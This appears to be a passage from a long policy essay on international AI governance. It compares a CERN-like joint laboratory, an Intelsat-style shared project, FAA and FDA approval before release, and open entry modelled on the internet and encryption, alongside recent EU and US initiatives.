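CERN also began with a problem of cost, because no European country after the Second World War could afford to match the superpowers' accelerators by itself. Seifert recounts in *All sounds good except when you look* that the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, and that the twelve founding states took more than four years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Frontier models would change greatly during a negotiation that long.

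The treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, and later practice gave the laboratory these features:

- Its members are states, and they agreed to collaborate on "pure scientific and fundamental" research.
- Each state pays roughly in proportion to its national income but has one vote on the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the contributions and has the same vote as Bulgaria.
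- The money goes mainly into machines that one country could hardly afford. The largest now is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss–French border, and thousands of physicists share its data.
- The organisation may have "no concern with work for military requirements".
- It must publish its results or make them generally available in some other way.

These rules depend on one another. A small country can safely help pay for a machine in Geneva because it will see everything the machine produces, and a large country gets no secret advantage for its larger contribution. Members could agree to this fairly easily because nobody expected to make money from discoveries in particle physics. One by-product, the World Wide Web, did turn out to be worth a fortune. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN in 1989, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. The members of an AI laboratory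 would know from the start that its results might be worth that much, and they would bargain with that in mind.

CERN is a poor precedent for ending a race, however. Brundage proposes that the leaders in AI merge, but CERN's founders wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which joined as a member. The Soviet Union and its allies opened their own joint laboratory at Dubna in 1956, while American physicists kept building accelerators. This competition did little harm because no country's security depended on who found a particle first.

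### Different laboratories under one name

People disagree about the form, function and purpose of such a laboratory, as RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) notes. The study reviews CERN's history and sorts earlier writers' ideas into five organisational concepts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, similarly distinguishes between a laboratory that supplies compute to any large research project, one that trains frontier models, one that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and one that studies how to understand and control AI systems.

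RAND proposes comparing its five concepts using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that the economist Michael Porter devised to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND suggests using them to find which concept would be most valuable and what obstacles there would be to building it.

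The table tries the method on two of the laboratories that Sastry and colleagues describe. The entries are the author's own judgements, not RAND's.

| Force | Frontier laboratory | Safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | Companies with more money and paying customers | Company safety teams and national institutes, whose work mostly adds to its own |
| New entrants | Any state or firm that can get enough chips | Welcome, since more researchers help |
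| Substitutes | Commercial and open-weight models | Companies' own tests |
| Suppliers | A few chipmakers, and researchers whom companies can outbid for | The same, plus the companies whose models it needs to study |
| Customers | Members that can already buy good models | Developers and governments that can ignore its findings |

All five of Porter's forces would put pressure on a frontier laboratory, which looks much harder to build than a safety laboratory. The safety laboratory's main weakness is its suppliers, because the companies it would study could refuse it access. Porter meant his framework for firms that want profits, which limits its use here. New entrants reduce a company's profit, but they would make a safety laboratory's job easier. A public laboratory can be worth having even though it loses money, as CERN does every year.

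### Open science and dangerous results

CERN could concentrate on physics because no company was building a rival collider or trying to hire its physicists with offers of shares. Private firms already lead AI development, so governments that wanted a joint frontier laboratory would have to outspend them, buy them or force them to merge. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. This would make use of the existing firms but, like an international agency that excluded China, would leave the main rivalry, between the US and China, in place.

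Publication is a harder problem. If the laboratory published everything, as CERN does, it would give a capable model to anyone who wanted to misuse it and its methods to rival developers. If it kept its weights and methods secret, member states would have to trust an institution whose work most of them couldn't check. Scientists might also be less keen to join if they couldn't publish.

The International Center for Future Generations proposes a compromise. *Building CERN for AI* recommends tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology, with member countries in control. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests shares that pay dividends from commercial models. The compromise is probably realistic, but it gives up much of what made CERN easy to join. Lower-tier members would pay for results they couldn't see, and a laboratory that had to pay dividends would have a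 reason to hold back research that competitors could copy.

Secrecy also gets harder as more countries join. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team. Americans there spied too, so keeping foreigners out would not have stopped the leaks. But each new member of an AI laboratory would bring staff, officials and perhaps a data centre. That would give thieves more chances to copy the model's weights, which they would need to do only once.

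A laboratory that did only safety research would have less to keep secret. Ho and colleagues keep their proposed AI Safety Project separate from the body that would develop frontier models, so governments could set up the project without deciding who controls that body. Frazier concludes in *Prioritizing International AI Research* that an international body would be better placed to study AI's risks than national or local ones. Chatham House says that a CERN-like safety body would need its own computing infrastructure and staff to manage relations with commercial laboratories.

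The laboratory's relations with companies would be difficult, because it would have to either persuade them to open their frontier models to it or train its own at great expense. It could do useful work on open-weight models in the meantime, but a method that works on those might fail on a more capable model.

Publishing safety research can also be harmful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and the technique later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A safety laboratory would still need someone to decide what to withhold, though much less often than a laboratory that trained frontier models.

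Some critics think any joint laboratory would be a diversion. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* favors campaigning for an agency like the IAEA, but would support a joint project if it came with a credible pause and brought DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together.

### Intelsat and shares in a monopoly

Research on an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, has usually taken CERN or the Manhattan Project as its model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) objects that AGI will mostly have commercial uses, not scientific or military ones. It recommends Intelsat as a model instead, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites.

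Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, began with 61% of the shares and managed the satellites. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States had accepted an international organisation because it would control it at first, and the other members agreed to this because they could renegotiate the terms later.

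This arrangement addresses two of the difficulties that CERN's rules would cause for AI. A country that provides most of the funding gets most of the influence, which gives the leading country a reason to join. Members also expect to earn money, so they don't have to present the results as pure science.

Forethought's plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat. It mainly aims to give one project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. It could then outvote all its partners combined on any question that needed only a simple majority, so the safeguard against dictatorship would depend on which decisions required a larger majority.

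Intelsat's history also suggests that a shared AGI project would not include every rival. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems could operate side by side without much danger, but a second AGI project would defeat the purpose of the shared one.

Another difference is that Intelsat's members could not copy a satellite. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought wants strong information security and wants members to divide control over the weights. Dividing control would make it harder for one government to seize the model, but it would also require security to hold in several countries.

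*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies, rather than a shared laboratory, develop AGI under government rules, and that people and states around the world buy shares in them. The paper claims that this is more practical than CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. The plan does seem faster to set up, because the companies and stock markets already exist. But shareholders in competing firms usually want their own firm to win, so the plan would do little by itself to slow a race.

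### What Europe has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. Belfield cites a Euractiv report from that month saying she had given "a nod" to a €100 billion proposal. In Paris in February 2025, she said that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success, and the Commission linked this to a plan for very large data centres called AI gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters (*Schweiz riskiert Ausschluss aus dem «Cern für KI»*).

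The table shows how far the three main European projects had got by early December 2026. Seven countries launched the last one under a different name, but it resembles CERN more than the other two do.

| Project | What it is | Money | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) | A "virtual institute" linking existing centres | €107 million in grant calls | Launched in November 2025; still a pilot in June 2026 |
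| AI gigafactories | Up to seven data centres | Up to €10 billion in public money hoped for; about €1 billion committed in July | No bids by 22 October; deadline moved to 3 December |
| EFAI (European Future AI Initiative) | A non-profit laboratory | Over €1 billion announced, partly in kind | Announced on 2 December; operations due in 2027 |

RAISE is officially how the Commission is keeping von der Leyen's promise, as Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* explains. Its grant calls come to about a thousandth of the €100 billion proposal. *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* reports another €600 million from Horizon Europe for researchers' time on the gigafactories, which don't exist yet. *The European Commission is playing with words*, also published by Science|Business, argues that such initiatives fall far short of CERN, which twelve countries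 created by binding treaty. That complaint is fair, because although RAISE may well help a biologist get computing time, it has no shared machine of its own and no treaty.

The gigafactories would at least provide expensive equipment. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 member states had agreed to buy computing time together. But the chips would still be American, as Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) notes. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. The Commission extended the deadline because nobody had bid, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. Bidders often wait until the last weeks, so this doesn't prove that companies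 have lost interest. Even if all seven open, they will rent out computing power rather than do research as a joint laboratory would.

EFAI is the only one of the three that plans to hire its own researchers. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg intend to form a public consortium, open to other states, to own the laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The researchers will work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. That focus is sensible for a laboratory with perhaps a thirtieth of the money Juijn and colleagues thought a world-class developer would need.

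Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. One of them, AMD, sells AI chips. CERN Courier warns that new international research bodies will have to deal with possible capture by multinational companies, a danger that CERN's founders hardly faced. The seven governments are still studying whether to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

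In October, CERN itself also agreed with the French company Mistral to build Flare, an AI model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN wants the whole physics community to be able to use it. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that the two gave no budget or timetable. CERN's open approach suits Flare because a model that reconstructs collisions is of little use to a criminal.

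EFAI's results could be worth more to companies than CERN's. Its founders want open science and also hope researchers will start businesses. They have not yet decided under which licences the laboratory will publish its results, models or weights.

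## The case for approval before release: aircraft and medicines

A shared laboratory would leave companies free to sell whatever models they trained themselves. Aircraft and medicines can be dangerous, so governments bar companies from selling them until a regulator has accepted evidence of their safety. People who want the same prior approval for frontier AI usually cite the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

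Supporters of prior approval argue that buyers can't judge the safety of some products themselves. A passenger can't inspect an engine, and a patient can't see whether a pill will damage the liver. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recalls Clark Stanley, whose snake-oil liniment federal chemists tested in 1916 and found to be mostly mineral oil. Stanley was fined $20. In most markets customers can learn from a bad purchase, but not from a fatal crash, so supporters say the maker should prove a product is safe before release.

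Approval can also help honest manufacturers. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only what an average one is worth, which drives the better sellers out. A trusted regulator can prevent this. Doctors will prescribe a new drug they know little about if the FDA has examined the trials, so the market for good drugs grows.

Prior approval also gives companies a stronger reason to obey the law than fines do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms budget for fines every year, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug until it satisfies the regulator.

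### How the FAA certifies an airliner

Approval of an airliner has four stages, and the last continues for as long as the aircraft flies:

1. **Design.** The manufacturer applies for a type certificate. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, including special conditions for features that nobody foresaw when writing them, and on how it will show that it meets each rule. Its engineers then supply calculations, ground tests and flight tests. A new type usually takes five to nine years.
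2. **Production.** The manufacturer shows that its factory can reliably build copies that match the approved design.
3. **Each aircraft.** Every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.
4. **Service.** Manufacturers and airlines report serious faults. The FAA can order owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

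Copies of a model's weights are identical, so an AI regulator could mostly skip the checks on production and on each copy. It would have more work at the design stage, because developers alter their models far more often than Boeing alters an airliner.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators sort the possible failures of an airliner's systems by the harm each could do, and the worse the harm, the rarer the failure has to be.

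| Failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The catastrophic limit comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

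1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can test this directly, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. Engineers instead work out which parts would have to fail together and combine their failure rates. Suppose either of an aircraft's two control computers can do the job alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if both computers rely on one power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the risk is 100 times too high. Much of the work is therefore a search for shared causes of failure. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

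Engineers don't calculate a failure rate for software, because a program with a bug will fail whenever the right conditions arise. Regulators look instead at how rigorously the company specified, wrote and checked the code. This approach would be hard to apply to an AI model, because nobody writes its weights line by line.

### Reporting without blame

Aviation also depends on people admitting mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

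In 1976 the FAA and NASA started a confidential reporting system. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally won't punish someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Under ICAO's standards, accident investigators look for causes and don't assign blame.

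AI developers could fairly easily copy this protection for people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test is much more useful than one who keeps quiet. Extending the protection to whole companies would be riskier, because a company could escape the consequences of knowingly ignoring a danger by reporting it.

### How the FDA approves a medicine

A medicine goes through a longer series of tests, and most candidates fail somewhere along the way:

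1. **Laboratory work.** The company tests the drug on cells and animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people.
2. **Phase I.** Between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy, take it so that researchers can check for toxic effects and find a safe dose.
3. **Phase II.** Up to several hundred patients take it to see whether it seems to work.
4. **Phase III.** Researchers assign patients at random, often 300 to 3,000 of them, to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results.
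5. **Approval.** The FDA examines the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the company may not promote it for them.
6. **Monitoring.** The company and doctors report side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Monitoring after approval is often weak. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

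The FAA can rely heavily on analysis because engineers understand how an aircraft's parts work together. Biologists understand the human body much less well, so the FDA relies on trials in patients. But trials reveal only fairly common harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Tens of millions of people took the painkiller Vioxx after it went on sale in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

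The two agencies also judge risk differently. The FDA sets no fixed limit on harm, and it approves highly toxic cancer drugs because the disease is worse. To make that comparison, it has to know what the drug is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use to weigh against its risks.

Frontier AI seems to combine the harder part of approving medicines with the harder part of approving aircraft. Developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its parts, so they have to observe it, as doctors observe patients. But society would want the disasters that worry developers most to be at least as rare as plane crashes.

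### Certificates that cross borders

An airliner may land in several countries in one day, so it would be impractical for each of them to inspect it from scratch. For visiting aircraft, the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, requires a country to recognise another member's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. To sell a new design abroad, a manufacturer needs the foreign regulator's approval too, but agreements between regulators make that easier. The United States and the European Union, for example, accept many of each other's findings.

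According to Microsoft's case study of ICAO, technical experts draft each standard, two-thirds of the 36-member Council must approve it, and it takes effect unless a majority of the 193 member states object. A state can announce that it will deviate, but other states may eventually refuse its airlines as a result.

ICAO has no power to punish a state, so the big aviation markets enforce its standards. The FAA checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to those standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if their government fails. China has written ICAO's minimum standards into law as the condition for accepting foreign certificates.

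Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a similar system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify a country only after checking that the country had adopted common safety rules and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee developers, so a government wouldn't have to give international inspectors access to its companies' secrets.

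They suggest that each certified country should license three things:

- frontier models that take more than a set amount of computation to train, perhaps 10^24 operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

The suggested threshold for models is a hundredth of the one Belfield used a year later, so it would cover many more of them.

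Trager and colleagues suggest that, as a condition of certification, countries should have to ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes effort, so each government hopes another will do it. Under this proposal the punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change the rules. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

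The import ban looks like the weakest part. Officials can see an airliner when it lands, but a foreign AI model can reach its customers over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used such a model to design a car. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. The plan also needs someone to put pressure on the leading AI powers. Small countries follow ICAO's rules partly because their airlines want to fly to the United States, but it is hard to see who could make the United States comply by threatening to refuse its AI.

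### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition also spreads a regulator's mistakes. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign regulators relied heavily on its work. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both crashes a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know this.

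Boeing had done much of the checking itself. The FAA can't hire enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The people approving the work were therefore employed by a company that wanted to finish quickly because it was losing sales to Airbus.

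The FAA was also slow to act on evidence from aircraft already in service. After the first crash it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, so production checks had failed too.

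Even so, aviation remains very safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Pilot training and air traffic control deserve some of the credit, but the MAX is a poor argument for letting manufacturers certify themselves. The more worrying lesson is that even an experienced regulator came to depend on the company it regulated. An AI regulator might be dependent from the start. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

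### What waiting costs

The FDA's most famous success was delaying the sale of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who received the thalidomide application in 1960, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

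In the years that followed, the stricter law often meant that Americans got useful new medicines later than Europeans did. Regulators have reason to be too cautious, because the public notices people who die from a bad drug but rarely those who die waiting for a good one.

Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, and its decisions have become much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn by companies for safety reasons had cost at most 56,000 years of life. These figures support a better-staffed FDA, but they are little evidence for or against dropping the trials, which take far longer than the agency's review. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the main costs of approval come from the experiments, not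 from the decision itself.

Several years of trials would amount to a ban on a frontier AI model, because newer models would overtake it before the trials ended. A review of a month or two would be much less burdensome, but it would also reveal much less about the model.

### An FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. They see two advantages in this combination: companies test more than they otherwise would, and they want to stay on good terms with a regulator that will also judge their next product. The European Union's AI Act, which Hatz traces to product-safety law, also requires some checks before release, but Carpenter and Ezell don't count it as approval regulation.

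They then ask what makes the system work for medicines and whether AI has the same features. The table summarises their six conditions.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can modify after approval |
| Companies the regulator can identify | A sponsor that applies for approval | A few known developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy their models |
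| Tests that measure the danger | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | Harms that may never have happened before |
| Tests the regulator can see | Registered trials | Mostly private tests, which companies may not fully document |
| Development the regulator can see | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale | Big training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power, but small projects may go unnoticed |
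| A supportive industry | A manageable number of firms, with doctors controlling use | An unsettled industry with no equivalent of the prescribing doctor |

Approval before release may also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials usually does no harm if it isn't sold, but someone could steal an AI model that a regulator had refused to approve. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need permission for a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. That would give the regulator far more control over research than the comparison with the FDA suggests.

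They conclude that the right conditions may not exist yet, though they could develop. The FDA had no veto over most drugs under the original 1906 law and took more than half a century to acquire its modern powers. Competition between countries didn't necessarily weaken standards, as European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach. They recognise that this patient view has a weakness, since a severe AI disaster might leave no opportunity to learn from it. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it also lists several things a government should do before applying the system to frontier models.

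American politicians have acted before these questions are settled. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the White House planned in August to exempt lower-cost open models from vetting. CBS News reported in September that officials had finished the testing framework but not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

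Several members of Congress want AI regulation closer to the FDA's. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a law that would require federal approval of high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

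A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. That is much closer to the drug law of 1938 than to the FDA's current rules. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by running out of time.

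The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes prior approval, argues that the voluntary system is in some ways worse than an FDA-style regulator. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce and shut the models down until it had privately negotiated a solution. The FDA, by contrast, must decide on technical grounds, and companies know the procedure in advance. Cato wants Congress to limit any review to significant risks and give companies a way to challenge the result.

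## The case for open entry: the internet and encryption

Opponents of prior approval have a precedent in the internet. Larry Page and Sergey Brin didn't need a regulator's permission to launch Google, and the hobbyists who built much of the early web didn't need it either. Under open entry, anyone may release a product but is responsible for the harm it causes. Adam Thierer, who works at a free-market think tank in Washington, calls this "permissionless innovation". In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

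Supporters of open entry say that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology, so officials who have to approve each use will block some of the best. One example is podcasting, which distributes episodes through RSS, an open format that any app can read. In *Open Rules and Protocols, Including Section 230, Fuel ‘Permissionless Innovation’*, Saxena (2026) reports that the economist Shane Greenstein told a panel this gave firms with new ideas distribution "without restriction". Another example is the video recorder, which Shapiro defends in *The War on Platforms is a War on Innovation* as a tool with many lawful uses. Film studios sued Sony over it, lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, and later made a fortune from home video. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a video recorder, which strengthens the argument. But its worst uses are also hard to foresee, and people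 who want prior approval are mainly worried about those.

Supporters also say that requiring permission favours incumbents. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a big firm can hire lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. This worry is fair for people who adapt existing models, but it has less force at the frontier, where the cost of training already keeps most start-ups out.

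The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) attributes America's lead in digital technology to open entry. It counts 18 American firms among the 25 largest digital companies and blames Europe's weakness on rules imposed in advance. American firms did well under light rules, but they also had a huge home market, plentiful venture capital and decades of publicly funded research.

### Openness as a safety measure

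The third argument is that openness lets outsiders find faults. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park. Its 1,821 signatories include Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; the security expert Bruce Schneier; and Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's AI panel.

The signatories admit that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary ones. They argue that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and call openness "an antidote, not a poison". They want independent research, better tools for regulators and lower barriers for new developers. They say they disagree about how to release open models, so signing didn't commit anyone to publishing every model's weights. Vermeer thinks people who hold this view still need to explain how openness would deal with the most serious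 risks, or with rival countries that don't share the norm.

Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI signed a similar letter in July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Many of them would profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many teams will find more vulnerabilities than one company can.

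The letter relies heavily on the success of open-source software, where outsiders who find a bug can publish a repair for everyone, and users such as banks want to install it. Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model too, but repairing them is harder. If researchers discover that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, its developer can train a safer version, but the old copies will still work and criminals will have no reason to replace them.

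### How the internet is governed

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the early work on the internet, and by the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) managed the main long-distance network. According to Vermeer, the NSF told its regional networks to seek commercial customers, which lowered costs, and encouraged private firms to build their own long-distance networks. The NSF stopped funding its network in 1995. The government was a major early customer as well as an investor, but it let engineers decide how the technology should work.

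Many of the standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body without formal members. A proposal usually goes through four steps:

1. An engineer publishes a draft online, which anyone may do.
2. A working group discusses it on a public mailing list. The group doesn't vote. Its chairs look for "rough consensus", which means that the group has considered the serious objections, even if some people still disagree.
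3. A steering group reviews the draft, and editors publish the approved version in a numbered series called Requests for Comments.
4. Companies decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

Companies usually adopt the basic internet standards, because a firm that ignored them couldn't exchange data with everyone else. AI safety standards lack this incentive, since a chatbot that doesn't meet them still works. Governments or customers would have to supply another.

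An independent body can also refuse a government's request. According to Vermeer, the IETF once rejected a US request to change its protocols to make lawful interception easier, because it thought the change would harm security and privacy. This will reassure people who fear surveillance, but it might not reassure a government that wants an AI standards body to protect national security.

Domain names need a central coordinator, because two websites can't share one address. ICANN, a private non-profit in California, has coordinated them since 1998. It decides which new endings to add alongside .com and .org, and it contracts with companies to run them. The American government supervised ICANN's work by contract until 2016. Entry is less open here, as ICANN charged a $185,000 application fee for a new ending in 2012.

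Section 230 also limits the liability of intermediaries, so a site can host millions of comments without checking each one first. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or copyright claims.

### Encryption as a warning

Supporters of open entry can also point to the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation (NSF) to stop funding such research. In 1979 it tried talking publicly with academics instead, and they accepted a limited security review.

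That agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to export it. In the 1990s they could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits, or products with key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key for the authorities. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a computer testing a billion keys a second would take to try every key of a given length.

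| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Computers were slower then, but in 1995 a French researcher still broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's export browser in eight days.

People who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it into computers overseas. The government's alternative, the Clipper chip of 1993, relied on two federal agencies to hold its keys in escrow. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow and still use the encryption.

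In 1996 the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". According to Vermeer, its report found some evidence that the controls had significantly harmed American software companies, which lost market share to foreign firms not subject to them, though Vermeer gives no figure for the lost sales. The report also found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption within the United States, which weakened the country's own security. Court cases and legislation then made the controls harder to enforce, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

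The weak versions lasted much longer. Engineers had written "export-grade" options into common standards, and many websites left them switched on. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick a browser and a website into using one of these options, then break the key with about $100 worth of rented computing. In 2023 other researchers reported a flaw in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use in many countries. One of its ciphers secretly cut an 80-bit key to 32 bits. Requiring AI developers to build in special access for the authorities could create the same kind of weakness.

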